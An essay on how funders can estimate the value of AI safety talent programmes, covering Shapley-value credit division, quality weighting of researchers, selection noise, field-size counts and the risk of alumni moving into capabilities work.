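If a donor sets aside a $100,000 prize for the past work that produced Ines, the payments have to add up to the full amount. Dividing the prize by Shapley values would meet that requirement and give something to each of the two interchangeable fellowships. Both would get nothing if the donor paid for but-for impact.

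A funder who applies both methods at once will also undercount a grant's impact. The essay gives the example of an election worth $10 billion that a candidate wins with ten million votes. It warns that a voter who takes a ten-millionth of the benefit, then multiplies it by the chance of casting the deciding vote, will conclude that voting is pointless. Commenters replied that one would use the share or the chance, but not both. Similarly, if a grant has a one-in-three chance of having been necessary for a researcher, its expected but-for impact is a third of a researcher. Dividing by three again because two other programmes were involved would reduce it to a ninth.

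### Parfit's miners

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against the idea that the good each person does is their share of the total a group achieves. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Four others are ready to go. If you join them, five people save a hundred, so your share is twenty lives. You could instead save ten other people on your own. Counting by shares, you should join the four, but they would save all the miners without you, and the ten other people would die.

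In a second case, there are only four rescuers including you, and all four are necessary. Your share of the credit is now 25 lives, and you could save 50 elsewhere. If you save the 50 instead, the hundred miners die.

Parfit tries to repair the rule. In the first case, you could subtract what your arrival takes from the others' shares. The other four would have had 25 lives each without you and have 20 each with you, so you take 20 from them, which cancels your own 20 and makes your contribution zero. In the second case, you could add the 75 lives you make possible for the others to your own 25, for a total of 100. With both repairs, the rule no longer divides credit. Each of the four rescuers in the second case counts as saving 100 lives, and Parfit sees no objection to that.

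The Shapley value, calculated for the rescue alone, gives the same 20 and 25 as equal division, because the rescuers are interchangeable. But its defenders can reply that the calculation should include your alternative. Sempere includes alternatives when he calculates Shapley values for charities. In his example, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1m on bednets and the Gates Foundation adds $400,000, which it would otherwise have spent on something half as good. AMF's Shapley value is $1.1m, because it gets some credit for Gates spending its money better.

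In Parfit's second case, you come last in a quarter of the orders in which the four of you could join, and there you add a hundred lives. In the rest, you add the 50 you could save alone. Your Shapley value is therefore 62.5, and you join the rescue because that is more than 50. The repair works, but it requires you to know the best that every possible group could achieve, and if you know that, you already know that four people on the platform will save more lives than you can save elsewhere.

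### When other people are still deciding

David Manheim argues in *Cooperative or competitive altruism* that counting only but-for impact makes people worse at cooperating. In his example, three teams work on a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so their but-for impacts add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If a vaccine were worth three times what a team costs, each team counting this way would expect a return of 0.375 times its cost, and nobody would try.

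A commenter replied that 12.5% is right only if a team is certain that the other two will go ahead. If the other teams are still deciding too, and might drop out for the same reason, the team has more reason to continue. The commenter thought people with the same goals should talk and agree on how many teams there should be.

With the commenter's numbers, Shapley values can also lead to too much work, for example if a success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2.

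| Teams | Chance of a success | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 |

One or two teams would be best. With three, each team's Shapley value is a third of 7, or 2.33. That is more than its cost of 2, so all three take part. Sempere gives an informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together get the most from their money. In this example they don't, unless each team also has something better to do.

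As a compromise, Toby Ord, whom Manheim quotes, proposed using Shapley values only "when the other agents' decisions are still 'live'" and treating decisions already made as fixed. If Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice should complete it, because that gets 15 units and her separate project gets 10. Manheim accepted this and agreed that Shapley values are sometimes the wrong tool. He added that a large funder rarely acts last even when it seems to, because other donors watch what it does this year and adjust next year. Coefficient Giving is in this position. If it always rescues programmes that other donors have half-funded, those donors may learn to leave the other half to it.

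A careful but-for estimate should include how others react to a grant. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* asks readers to compare the actual world with one in which the others do what they would have done in your absence, which may differ from what they actually did. If another funder would have rescued a fellowship, the first funder's grant freed the other funder's money for something else. One commenter on the piece agreed that a perfect calculation would lead to the right decision, but said that organisations don't make perfect calculations. Suppose several recruitment groups each report raising $1.10 for every dollar they spend, but they all count the same donations. Each group looks slightly worthwhile, though together they may have spent more than they raised.

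Parfit came to think that consequentialists need to consider only the effects of single acts, even when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. In 1984 he had discussed two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, so he explained the wrong by what the two did together. He withdrew this in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "the mistake was mine". He argued instead that a person deciding what to do cannot be sure how others will act, and should choose whatever has the best expected effects. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson also denied that consequentialists need to look at sets of acts, while Ben Eggleston defended the 1984 view but thought it conflicted with Parfit's argument against crediting each person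 with a share of the total.

The later view is more useful to a funder considering two interchangeable fellowships. If there is a 20% chance that the other will close, keeping this one open is worth a fifth of a researcher for each person like Ines, which is more than the zero implied by its past record. If the same funder pays for both, it can close one, but it then has to revalue the remaining one, whose but-for impact has risen from zero to one researcher for each such person.

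### Who gets a share

A programme's Shapley value, unlike its but-for estimate, depends on how many other contributors an evaluator lists. Ines was necessary to her own career, and if she counts as a contributor, the course, fellowship and grant get a quarter each instead of a third. Adding the professor who taught her and the friend who lent her a book would reduce these shares further. If the fellowship then listed its training phase and its research phase as two necessary contributors, it would get twice the course's share.

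Sempere shows how large this effect can be with a hypothetical Indian state, where a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead to 500,000 more vaccinations at clinics the government has already paid for. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets half the credit, and its cost is $0.40 per vaccination credited to it. If the same government work is counted as the work of ten bodies, all of them necessary, the charity gets one eleventh of the credit and the cost rises to $2.20.

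A funder's share of the credit also depends on how much other funders can give. Sempere models a world with 500 projects, each worth 1% less than the one before. If one foundation can fund 450 of them and there is no other money, its Shapley value is 50% of everything the projects achieve. If it can fund only 250 and ten smaller foundations can fund 20 each, 450 projects still get funded, but its share drops to about 8% because the smaller foundations could have paid for the best projects. By this logic, the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund raises Coefficient Giving's share of the credit for grants it was already making.

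Shapley values can still be useful for dividing a prize if the people who set it up agree on the list of contributors beforehand. But when a programme advertises a cost per researcher calculated with Shapley values, that number depends partly on how its evaluator drew up the list.

### Asking participants to split the credit

A simpler method is to ask alumni to divide 100 points among everything that brought them into the field. This prevents double counting, as long as all the programmes use the same answers.

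The split needs an option for "this would have happened anyway". Without it, someone who was certain to enter AI safety still divides 100 points among the programmes, which together get credit for a researcher they did not produce. Even with that option, the points reflect how important each programme felt. Ines might give 50 points to a life-changing course and five to the grant that paid her rent, though she would have had to leave without the grant.

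To calculate real Shapley values, an evaluator would have to ask alumni how likely they would have been to become researchers with every possible combination of their programmes. That means eight probabilities for three programmes, as in the table for Ines, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Few alumni could give a probability for having attended, for example, the second, fourth and fifth of their programmes but not the others.

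A funder needs far fewer estimates. For each grant, it can ask how likely the person would have been to enter the field without that programme, and then how likely without any of the programmes it pays for. Ines would answer 60% for the course, 30% for the fellowship, 60% for the grant, and 10% for all three together. The first three answers help with decisions about single grants, and the last shows that the funder's whole portfolio added 0.8 of a researcher, not 1.2. A shared list of alumni would also help, because many people do more than one fellowship and are counted more than once when the fellowships' own totals are added up.

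### Judging a programme by its stage

Kidd has proposed that funders judge each programme by how well it performs its own stage, and then fund whichever stage most limits the flow of people. An introductory course would be judged by how many people it prepares for research training, and a fellowship by how many trainees it prepares for a job. Funders would not need to divide the credit for Ines among programmes. In a list of questions for field-builders, Kidd asks whether they are "addressing a gap in the talent pipeline". *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* takes a similar approach. It maps where people come from and where they go to learn more, to find "leaks", the stages that work less well than they could.

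Suppose courses prepare 400 people a year for a fellowship, fellowships have 100 places, and employers can hire 60 of the fellows. The field gains 60 researchers a year. Adding 100 course graduates or 50 fellowship places would not change that, but ten more jobs would add ten researchers. If any one of the three stages disappeared, the field would lose all 60, so each stage has a but-for impact of 60 and a Shapley value of 20. Neither figure shows that the next dollar should go to jobs, because both measure the value of having a whole stage, and the funder is deciding whether to make one larger.

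Linsefors, of AI Safety Camp, rejects the stage model because real careers are not linear. Her own programme is hard to place in that model. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* describes the camp as "part incubator and part talent funnel", and an incubator produces projects and organisations that may never pass through a later programme. Some alumni see the camp as an early step. One wrote in a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that its participants are more junior than those at MATS, so it feels more like an early educational programme. But the Apollo researcher still uses work they did at the camp.

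If 15 of the 60 new hires each year came straight from camp projects, a funder who judged the camp by how many people it sent on to fellowships would miss all 15. The funder would also overestimate how many hires would be lost if the fellowships closed, since some people can get hired without one.

Linsefors's objection weakens Kidd's way of judging programmes more than it weakens his advice on where to spend. The number of jobs can be the main limit on how many people do research, whatever route they take. If employers have room for only 60 people, the total is the same whether the 61st candidate comes from a camp or a fellowship. To judge the camp itself, a funder would have to follow its alumni wherever they went and estimate how many more people would be doing research if the camp had run ten more projects.

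## Weighting researchers by quality

Counting researchers treats a brilliant one and a mediocre one as equal. The general formula corrects for this with the quality weight, *q*. Doubling *q* doubles a grant's estimated value, as does doubling the number of people it brought into the field, but funders have much less evidence for choosing *q* than for estimating that number.

### Four meanings of quality

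Suppose Ines, the physics graduate, has high ability, meaning she learns fast and has original ideas, so she would do better research than most people on any team. After eight years she may also have seniority, meaning she knows how to plan projects and supervise juniors. The value of her topic is a separate matter, since someone much less able could also study the inner workings of neural networks. Some jobs also give whoever holds them a lot of influence, such as a grantmaking job that directs $30M a year.

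Using one number for all four leads to mistakes. For example, researchers take years to become senior. Suppose Ines counts as one standard researcher for her first five years and as three for the next five. With a 20% annual discount, her ten years are worth 6.7 standard years. Giving her a weight of 3 from the start would double that to 13.4.

Most of the value of an influential job would exist even if the runner-up were hired. If the job is worth 5.5 standard researchers with Ines in it and 5 with the runner-up, hiring Ines adds 0.5, plus whatever the runner-up does elsewhere. Research topic matters most for people who already do research, because moving them to a better topic may be the programme's only effect.

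The Center for AI Safety's models give separate weights to role, ability and topic. This works only if each weight excludes the effects of the other two. If a funder estimates ability from citations, which build up over a career, and then multiplies by a weight for seniority, the funder counts seniority twice.

### How unequal research output is

A few scientists account for a large share of the results. In *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, Nielsen and Andersen (2021) examined 4 million authors and 26 million papers. They found that the most-cited 1% of scientists had 21% of citations in 2015, up from 14% in 2000. In 2015, a scientist in that group had on average 26 times as many citations as one outside it.

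Researchers also vary widely in how much they publish. *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024) cites a survey of 17,211 scientists in 11 European systems, in which the most productive tenth produced about half of all research. On average, a scientist in that tenth produced nine times as much as one outside it.

Performance is far less unequal in research than in the most unequal fields. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd reviewed evidence from many kinds of work and found that, where results were very unequal, the top 1% accounted for from 4% to over 80% of the total, with startups at the upper end. Among cooks and mail carriers, the top 1% accounted for less than 4%.

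Fellows selected from a strong pool still differ in productivity. Todd's summary of the review, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (80,000 Hours, 2021), notes that differences often grow among high performers and are larger within the top 1% of scientists than among scientists in general.

But most of these figures measure success, which can vary far more than the quality of the work. One reader of the review pointed out that people tend to cite the same paper even if it is hardly better than the next best. Another argued that if a funder backs the second-best researcher, the work is probably not much worse, and the best researcher can still build on it. That reader doubted that a large lead in citations justifies an equally large lead in funding.

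### What selectors can predict

Only the predictable part of this inequality matters for admissions decisions. 80,000 Hours compares the problem to a lottery, where payouts are extremely unequal but every ticket had the same chance of winning. Someone who studied only past winners might conclude that some tickets are worth thousands of times more than others, but this wouldn't help them choose which ticket to buy next.

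Science is more predictable than that. Past citations predict future citations and prizes, and school students' scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict their later success in mathematics. Even so, Daniel and Todd's review left them slightly less confident that very large, predictable differences are common across fields.

*Quantifying lifetime productivity changes* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2025), the largest study of persistence in productivity, followed 320,564 scientists in 38 countries. It compared each scientist with others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, which removes much of the effect of topic and seniority. Of the scientists in the top tenth for productivity in mid-career, 52% had been in the top tenth early in their careers (48% in computer science) and only 0.5% in the bottom tenth.

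People selecting fellows can't expect to predict this well. "Early" in the study means the fifth to fourteenth years of publishing, and few fellowship applicants have a ten-year record. The study also includes only people who had published for at least 25 years and were still active, so it can't show who would leave research.

A hypothetical case shows how much the quality weight should shrink when a programme predicts researchers' output imperfectly. Suppose the top tenth of researchers will each produce nine times as much as the others, as in the European survey, and the programme picks the tenth of its applicants it thinks are best.

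| Share of picks who end up in the top tenth | Average output of picks | Average output of other applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10% (chance) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

If a programme could predict productivity from an application as well as Kwiek and Szymula could from ten years of papers, it should count its picks as about 3.5 times as productive as the others. If its picks were only twice as good as chance, the ratio would be 1.5.

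### One researcher's ratings of 60 juniors

There is very little evidence on predicting how good researchers will be in AI safety. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes figures from an anonymous senior researcher who had met 60 junior people already motivated by AI safety. The researcher scored how promising each person seemed now and how promising they had seemed at first, on a ten-point scale. The mean change was 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now scored highest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

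The mean change was small, so the researcher had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But most of the scores fell between 5 and 8, and a typical error of 1.37 points is nearly half that range. High first scores usually stayed the same or fell slightly, while low ones changed less predictably and tended to rise.

Even unbiased scores can give biased weights. Suppose each extra point doubles a researcher's value, and two researchers who both deserve a 6 are scored with errors, one 1.37 points too high and the other 1.37 too low. Their average score is still correct, but one is valued at 2.6 times the right amount and the other at 0.4 times, so their average value is overstated by about half.

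The data are also weak. The researcher guessed the first scores from memory, already knowing how the careers had gone, which could easily make the original impressions look more accurate than they were. But each impression came from a single meeting, and a selection panel usually has more information.

More information about candidates may help a panel less than it hopes. Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan that she often felt very uncertain about candidates even after long work trials. She mostly wanted to know how fast they would improve, which is harder to judge than what they can already do. Candidates' results also seemed to depend on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she had given them. Barnes thinks she probably missed the normal admission standard on the coding test for a machine learning bootcamp she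 attended.

Noise of this kind is useful for near-miss studies but bad for a funder who wants to give each fellow a different weight.

### Why averages mislead

Even with the right weights, a funder can get the wrong total by averaging too early. Suppose a bootcamp has 15 participants, three of them exceptional.

| Participants | Weight of each | Rise in chance of entering the field | Weighted researchers added |
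|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 20 points | 2.4 |
| All 15 | 2.8 on average | 17 points on average | 3.9 |

Multiplying the averages gives 15 × 2.8 × 0.17 = 7.1 weighted researchers, nearly twice the true total of 3.9. This shortcut applies the average rise of 17 percentage points to the three exceptional people, whose actual rise was only five.

The correct formula has an extra term:

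weighted researchers added = *N* × (mean weight × mean rise + covariance)

The covariance is the average across participants of (weight − mean weight) × (rise − mean rise). Here it is −0.216, because the people with the highest weights had the smallest rises. The total is then 15 × (0.476 − 0.216), or 3.9.

If the bootcamp instead raised the three exceptional people's chances by 20 percentage points and the others' by 5, the covariance would be positive. The true total would be 6.6, but multiplying the averages would give only 3.4.

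The general formula has the same problem if a funder uses averages in it. It also gives the wrong answer if more able people stay in the field longer or start later than others. The easiest remedy is to divide participants into a few groups, do the calculation for each group, and add up the results.

### Whether the best participants need the programme

The sign of the covariance is relevant to two views in the comments on the 17-programme audit. The ML4Good commenter expected a bootcamp's best three participants to outweigh the other 12, while Thomas-Walters told a different reader that the strongest applicants are the most likely to find a safety job anyway.

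Both are right in the example. The best three have a combined weight of 30 and the others have 12, so the three will do most of the valuable research. But they account for only 1.5 of the 3.9 weighted researchers that the bootcamp added. They would account for more than half if the bootcamp had raised their chances by more than eight percentage points instead of five.

Thomas-Walters offered no data for her claim, and it may not always hold. Very able people have good alternatives outside the field. Neel Nanda, for example, nearly took a job in finance. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) found that International Mathematical Olympiad participants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications than equally talented participants from rich countries. So talent alone doesn't get people into research. A programme in a place with few other routes into AI safety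 could have a large effect on its strongest participants, while one that recruits from well-connected groups at Harvard may have a much smaller effect.

Acceleration also favours the strongest participants, because a few months of an exceptional researcher's time are worth a lot. Suppose 90% of the best three participants and 30% of the other 12 would have entered the field without the bootcamp, and the bootcamp lets those people start six months sooner. Everyone who enters only because of the bootcamp does ten years of research starting now, discounted at 20%.

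| Source of value, in weighted discounted years | Best 3 | Other 12 |
|---|---|---|
| People who would not have entered | 7 | 11 |
| People who start six months sooner | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 13 |

The best three now account for over 60% of the value, even though the bootcamp barely changed whether they entered the field. But the strongest participants might also have been the quickest to find another way in. If the bootcamp saved them less than about two and a half months, the other 12 would again account for most of the value.

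In defence of MATS, Kidd points out that it pays less and has less prestige than a full-time job at a good safety organisation, so its best fellows would presumably have taken such a job if offered one. This is decent evidence that MATS doesn't delay them, but they might have received an offer a month later.

The commenter from ML4Good gave two reasons for running a bootcamp of 15 rather than admitting only the best participants, even if they provide most of the value: staff don't know exactly who the top three will be, and a larger group costs less per person. But in the commenter's experience, nobody from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted has ended up among the best tenth. Ruling people out is easier than identifying the best, which is consistent with one of the anonymous researcher's two best juniors having seemed below average in a single meeting.

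### Proxies for quality

Funders can't observe research quality directly, so they have to use signs of it, and most of these signs combine several of the four meanings.

Citations are easy to count, but they partly reflect a paper's topic. Crespo, Li and Ruiz-Castillo (2013), in *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality*, estimated that differences in citation habits between 22 broad fields account for 14% of all citation inequality. Citations may also reflect seniority. *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (Times Higher Education, 2021), a report on Nielsen and Andersen's study, suggested that senior researchers may be getting more of the credit as teams grow.

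A long record of success doesn't necessarily reflect ability either. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examines programmers whose software other people build on. The similarity in impact between a programmer's projects mostly faded as the projects got further apart, whereas if success came only from a lasting personal advantage, projects years apart would be as similar as consecutive ones. Lasting advantage explained only about a fifth of the similarity. Ibrahim and Zaki don't treat even that fifth as pure skill, since it could include visibility and position. They also cite a 2020 preprint in which Simkin argues that a similar measure for scientists reflects promotion more than the quality of the work.

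People can also change their behaviour to score better on a measure. Ibrahim and Zaki report that programmers increase their visible activity when they are about to look for a job. If funders judged a fellowship by citations, it could push its fellows towards popular topics and quick papers, and its alumni could cite one another.

An employer's decision to hire someone reflects more information than an application does, because it usually follows interviews and tests. But weighting researchers by who hires them does not separate the quality of the person from that of the post, and a programme can improve its record by admitting people who were about to be hired anyway. The weights also depend on which employers the funder approves of. One evaluator can give a job at OpenAI a positive weight and another a negative one, as with BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. Founders and independent researchers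 have no employer whose hiring decision could be used.

Kidd has suggested having a panel of experts assess the research that fellows produce by the end of a programme. Because the panel can read the work itself, its assessment is probably the best of these proxies for ability soon after a programme ends. Its members will still disagree, though. Chan notes that one of Redwood Research's papers received a 3, a 5 and a 9 from its first reviewers. Experts may also mark down a good researcher because they dislike the topic, so a commenter on Chan's post recommended judging juniors on skills that would be useful in many areas of safety research. The panel should also exclude the fellows' mentors, and it should assess work by rejected applicants alongside the fellows' work without being told who attended the programme.

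Later funding has the advantage that someone has put money behind the judgement. However, Bol and colleagues found that narrowly winning one grant led to more grants later without a measurable increase in publications, so a fellow's later grants may partly reflect the prestige of the fellowship. In AI safety, the same funder may also pay for both the fellowship and the later grants. If Coefficient Giving funds a fellowship and then its alumni, and counts the later grants as evidence of their quality, it is mostly checking whether its own judgement has changed. Alumni who know what it likes to fund can also write their proposals accordingly.

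Because the weights are so uncertain, it is often more useful to ask how large a weight would have to be to change a decision. The bootcamp in the example adds 2.55 people before weighting. If its best three participants each get a weight of 3, it adds 2.9 weighted researchers, and if they each get a weight of 30, it adds 6.9. Suppose a rival programme costs the same and adds four standard researchers. The bootcamp is the better choice only if its best three participants are each worth at least about 11 standard researchers. The funder can ask people who know their work whether that is believable.

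## Whether more researchers means more progress on alignment

A talent grant can add ten researcher-years and still do little to make advanced AI safe. In their assessment of AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin assume that more AI safety research is good, but note that this could be false if the research is ineffective or increases the risk from AI.

### A model of a field's output

Holton and Yagudin borrow a simple model from the economics of growth:

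field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Effort includes hours worked per week. Productivity is the quality of work a researcher produces in a given time. Allocation measures how well the field matches people to projects, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They argue that only the number of researchers can grow without limit, since a day has 24 hours, productivity has some maximum, and allocation can't exceed 1. They quote the growth economist Chad Jones, who says that rising education, more intensive research and better allocation have all driven past growth but "cannot go on forever", which leaves population as the main source of sustained growth.

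The argument applies better to an economy growing over centuries than to a field that may have ten useful years left. A factor with a ceiling can still be far below it. If allocation in AI safety is 0.5 out of a possible 1, perfect allocation would double the field's output, just as doubling the number of researchers would. The ceiling also doesn't show which factor is cheapest to raise now.

Holton and Yagudin's better reason for focusing on headcount is that a short camp probably can't change the other three factors for long. They also say those factors are very hard to measure. The difficulty of measuring them justifies leaving them out of the estimate, but it doesn't show that they are small.

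### Overlapping work

In the model, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. In practice, researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work or pursue the same easy problems. Economists commonly allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. With a power of 0.75, 10% more researchers produce about 7.4% more output (1.1^0.75 ≈ 1.074).

| Exponent | Gain from 10% more researchers | Gain from twice as many |
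|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 7.4% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 19% |

For a small grant, the exponent also equals the value of one more researcher relative to the average one. With an exponent of 0.75, the 23 researcher-years from the $4M fellowship in the earlier example would add about as much progress as 17 average researcher-years.

Researchers who would leave the field without funding also do work that overlaps with other people's, so overlap doesn't make the fellowship worse than paying them to stay. Overlap matters when a funder compares researchers with something else, such as computing power or a public campaign.

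The exponent of 0.75 is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have estimated it for alignment, and doing so would be hard because it requires measuring the field's output over many years and separating the effect of headcount from the effects of better models and more computing power. The exponent could be low if most newcomers train under the same few mentors and choose the same topics. It could be above 1 for a while if newcomers build tools that everyone uses or open up neglected topics. A funder who applies both the exponent and the usual 20% discount on later research also risks counting crowding twice, since the discount is already based partly on the idea that each researcher matters more in a small field.

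### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the most detailed recent count. It lists organisations that work on AI safety, found partly with an AI research tool, and estimates each one's full-time staff from its website.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two counts | Yearly growth in his fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
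| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | About 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | |

The two growth rates for non-technical work are far apart, and better counting probably explains some of the gap. The organisations on McAleese's non-technical list that already existed in 2022 now have about 290 staff. Either they have nearly tripled in size or the earlier count of 100 missed many people. The fitted rates could also easily understate growth, because McAleese's tables give only a founding year and a single staff number for each organisation. Curves based on those figures include growth from new organisations but not from hiring at existing ones.

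The totals could be too low or too high. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, said that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations. This leaves out academics who do the same work under another name, and many Chinese groups. The commenter put the center's own technical staff at about 18, while McAleese had 10. But someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on risks from very advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he used staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field.

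If the number of technical researchers has doubled since 2022 and the exponent is 0.75, one more technical researcher now adds 16% less than in 2022, other things being equal. With an exponent of 0.5, one more adds 29% less. Both reductions are small compared with the disagreements about what the researchers should do.

### Whether the research does much good

Far fewer than 600 people may be working on alignment itself. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post by two people who work in AI safety but not on alignment, says that few people are directly trying to align superintelligent AI. It names the Alignment Research Center (ARC), probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academics and independent researchers. Most others in AI safety do work such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, controlling models that might be misaligned, or policy. The post adds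 that this indirect work is also meant to lead to aligned superintelligence, and it takes no position on whether the balance between direct and indirect work is wrong.

One commenter thought the true figure was a few hundred people, counting those who work on supervising AI systems that are hard for humans to check, on how models generalise from training, and on interpretability. They also thought it very plausible that better scientific understanding and better measurement are most of what needs doing. Other commenters doubted that we could learn much about superintelligent models from methods for today's models, because those methods may work only while models are weak.

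The share of researchers whose work a funder considers useful can affect the value of a grant more than anything in the count. If only 30 of the 600 technical researchers do such work, and new entrants choose topics in the same proportions, 100 added researcher-years include five that the funder considers useful. If 300 do, they include 50. For scale, ARC has four full-time staff in McAleese's table, less than 1% of the technical total.

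A broader objection comes from the commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who thinks very little of the field's good comes from research. They consider most current alignment work useless, as they do most work in every field. A high share of useless work wouldn't by itself undermine a count of researcher-years. If one project in 20 matters and nobody can tell which in advance, a grant that adds twice as many researchers still adds twice as many useful projects.

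But the commenter thinks extra technical work is unlikely to make a big difference, except in a few neglected directions. They think explaining the risks does far more good, and they see a lot of value in using AI systems to help countries, companies and politicians coordinate.

If the commenter is right, ranking grants by researcher-years can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a researcher who only publishes for specialists is worth 1, and one who also explains the risks to officials and the public is worth 10. A fellowship that adds 20 researchers of the first kind is worth 20, while one that adds 10 of each is worth 110.

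Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has a higher opinion of what training programmes add through research. He told Bergal that MATS had been involved in "a huge amount of AI safety research that I'm happy exists", and he thinks it unclear whether MATS's training or Redwood's own research has worked better. He isn't a neutral judge, since MATS fellows work at Redwood, but he knows their research. Explanation and research also depend on each other to some extent, since much of what people in the field can tell officials about current models comes from experiments and evaluations.

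### Alumni who advance AI capabilities

Some alumni go on to make AI systems more powerful, and a funder who thinks this raises the risk should subtract their work from the total. According to the MATS figures quoted in the comments on Bergal's post, 49% of alumni were working on alignment or control, another 29% were researching alignment independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. That is about three people in capabilities for every 100 in safety, not counting the independent researchers.

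A commenter who speaks for MATS said that its long-term career data shows one alumnus in a capabilities role for every eight in safety roles. That is 12 or 13 for every 100, over four times the ratio in the survey. Alumni who had left safety may have been less likely to answer the survey, or more alumni may have changed jobs since.

The main defence of MATS is that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities, so each new person makes more difference there. In a commenter's hypothetical example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS adds 500 people to each side, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1.

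The argument works if, for example, dangerous AI will arrive after another 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, and what matters is how much safety research people complete before then.

| Where 1,000 alumni go | Years until dangerous AI | Years of safety research by then |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 500 to each side | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| 900 to capabilities, 100 to safety | 9.2 | 10,100 |

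The total in the last column depends only on the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers, so under these assumptions the commenter is right. But the last row shows that a programme could send 90% of its alumni into capabilities, bring the danger ten months closer, and still count as slightly beneficial.

Those ten months matter if governments need time to pass laws, or if each step in safety research has to wait for the one before. The break-even rate is then a matter of opinion. The commenter from MATS thought one new safety researcher of median ability probably offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, though they also considered ten a reasonable guess. A funder who thinks one capabilities researcher offsets one safety researcher would need much stronger evidence.

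The 8-to-1 figure also counts alumni by where they work, whether or not the programme led them there. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni work in safety and 10 in capabilities. If 70 of the 80 would have worked in safety anyway, and none of the 10 would have gone into capabilities, the programme added 10 researchers to each field. If the 10 would have gone into capabilities anyway, it added 10 to safety and none to capabilities. Each person the programme diverted from capabilities to safety means one more safety researcher and one fewer capabilities researcher.

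Job titles can also hide spillover. The forum post *a rocket interpretability analogy* warns that AI companies will repurpose safety research to build better products, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. A commenter on Bergal's post worried in particular about methods that make today's models reliable but won't work on much more capable ones. Such methods would let companies deploy AI more widely without solving the harder problem of making those later models reliable. An alumna who develops them would still be counted as a safety researcher.

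The largest potential harm is that concern about AI risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A commenter argued that if these companies count as results of capacity-building, then capacity-building has probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies should also credit it with the movement that warns about catastrophic risk. She thinks that without that movement, the world would face the same risks with less awareness of them, and the delay in AI development would have been too short to make up for this. She also expects future programmes to speed up AI much less than past ones did, because so much other money and interest is now in the field.

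Another commenter thought the average was misleading, because some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. Their rough test is whether a programme sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or to positions where they mainly help others understand what is happening. A funder who accepts this test should give some researcher-years a negative value.

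### People who do something other than research

Nearly half of the people in McAleese's count work outside technical safety. Some do governance research, but others run organisations, campaign or advise governments.

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd says founders are neglected partly because academics and individual technical workers popularised AI safety. He thinks their communities generally admire original research more than raising money and organising people. Counting researcher-years can reinforce that preference, because it gives a founder no credit unless an evaluator estimates how much research she made possible.

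Holton and Yagudin's model can express the contributions of managers and grantmakers in terms of researchers. A manager who makes 30 researchers 10% more productive adds as much as three average researchers. A grantmaker who improves allocation by 1% across 600 technical researchers adds as much as six average researchers, or about eight new ones if progress scales with the number of researchers to the power of 0.75. The model doesn't cover people who draft laws, so a funder has to value that work separately.

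### Growing too fast

Rapid growth leaves a field with many beginners. If it grows by 25% a year and nobody leaves, 36% of its people joined in the last two years. At 40% a year, the rate between McAleese's two counts, nearly half did. Newcomers may then learn what good work looks like mostly from other newcomers. *PSA* was prompted by someone who thought a large fraction of the safety community was working directly on aligning superintelligence.

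Bergal acknowledges that capacity-building can misrepresent important ideas, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, among the substantial harms, but believes the overall effect of capacity-building has been very positive.

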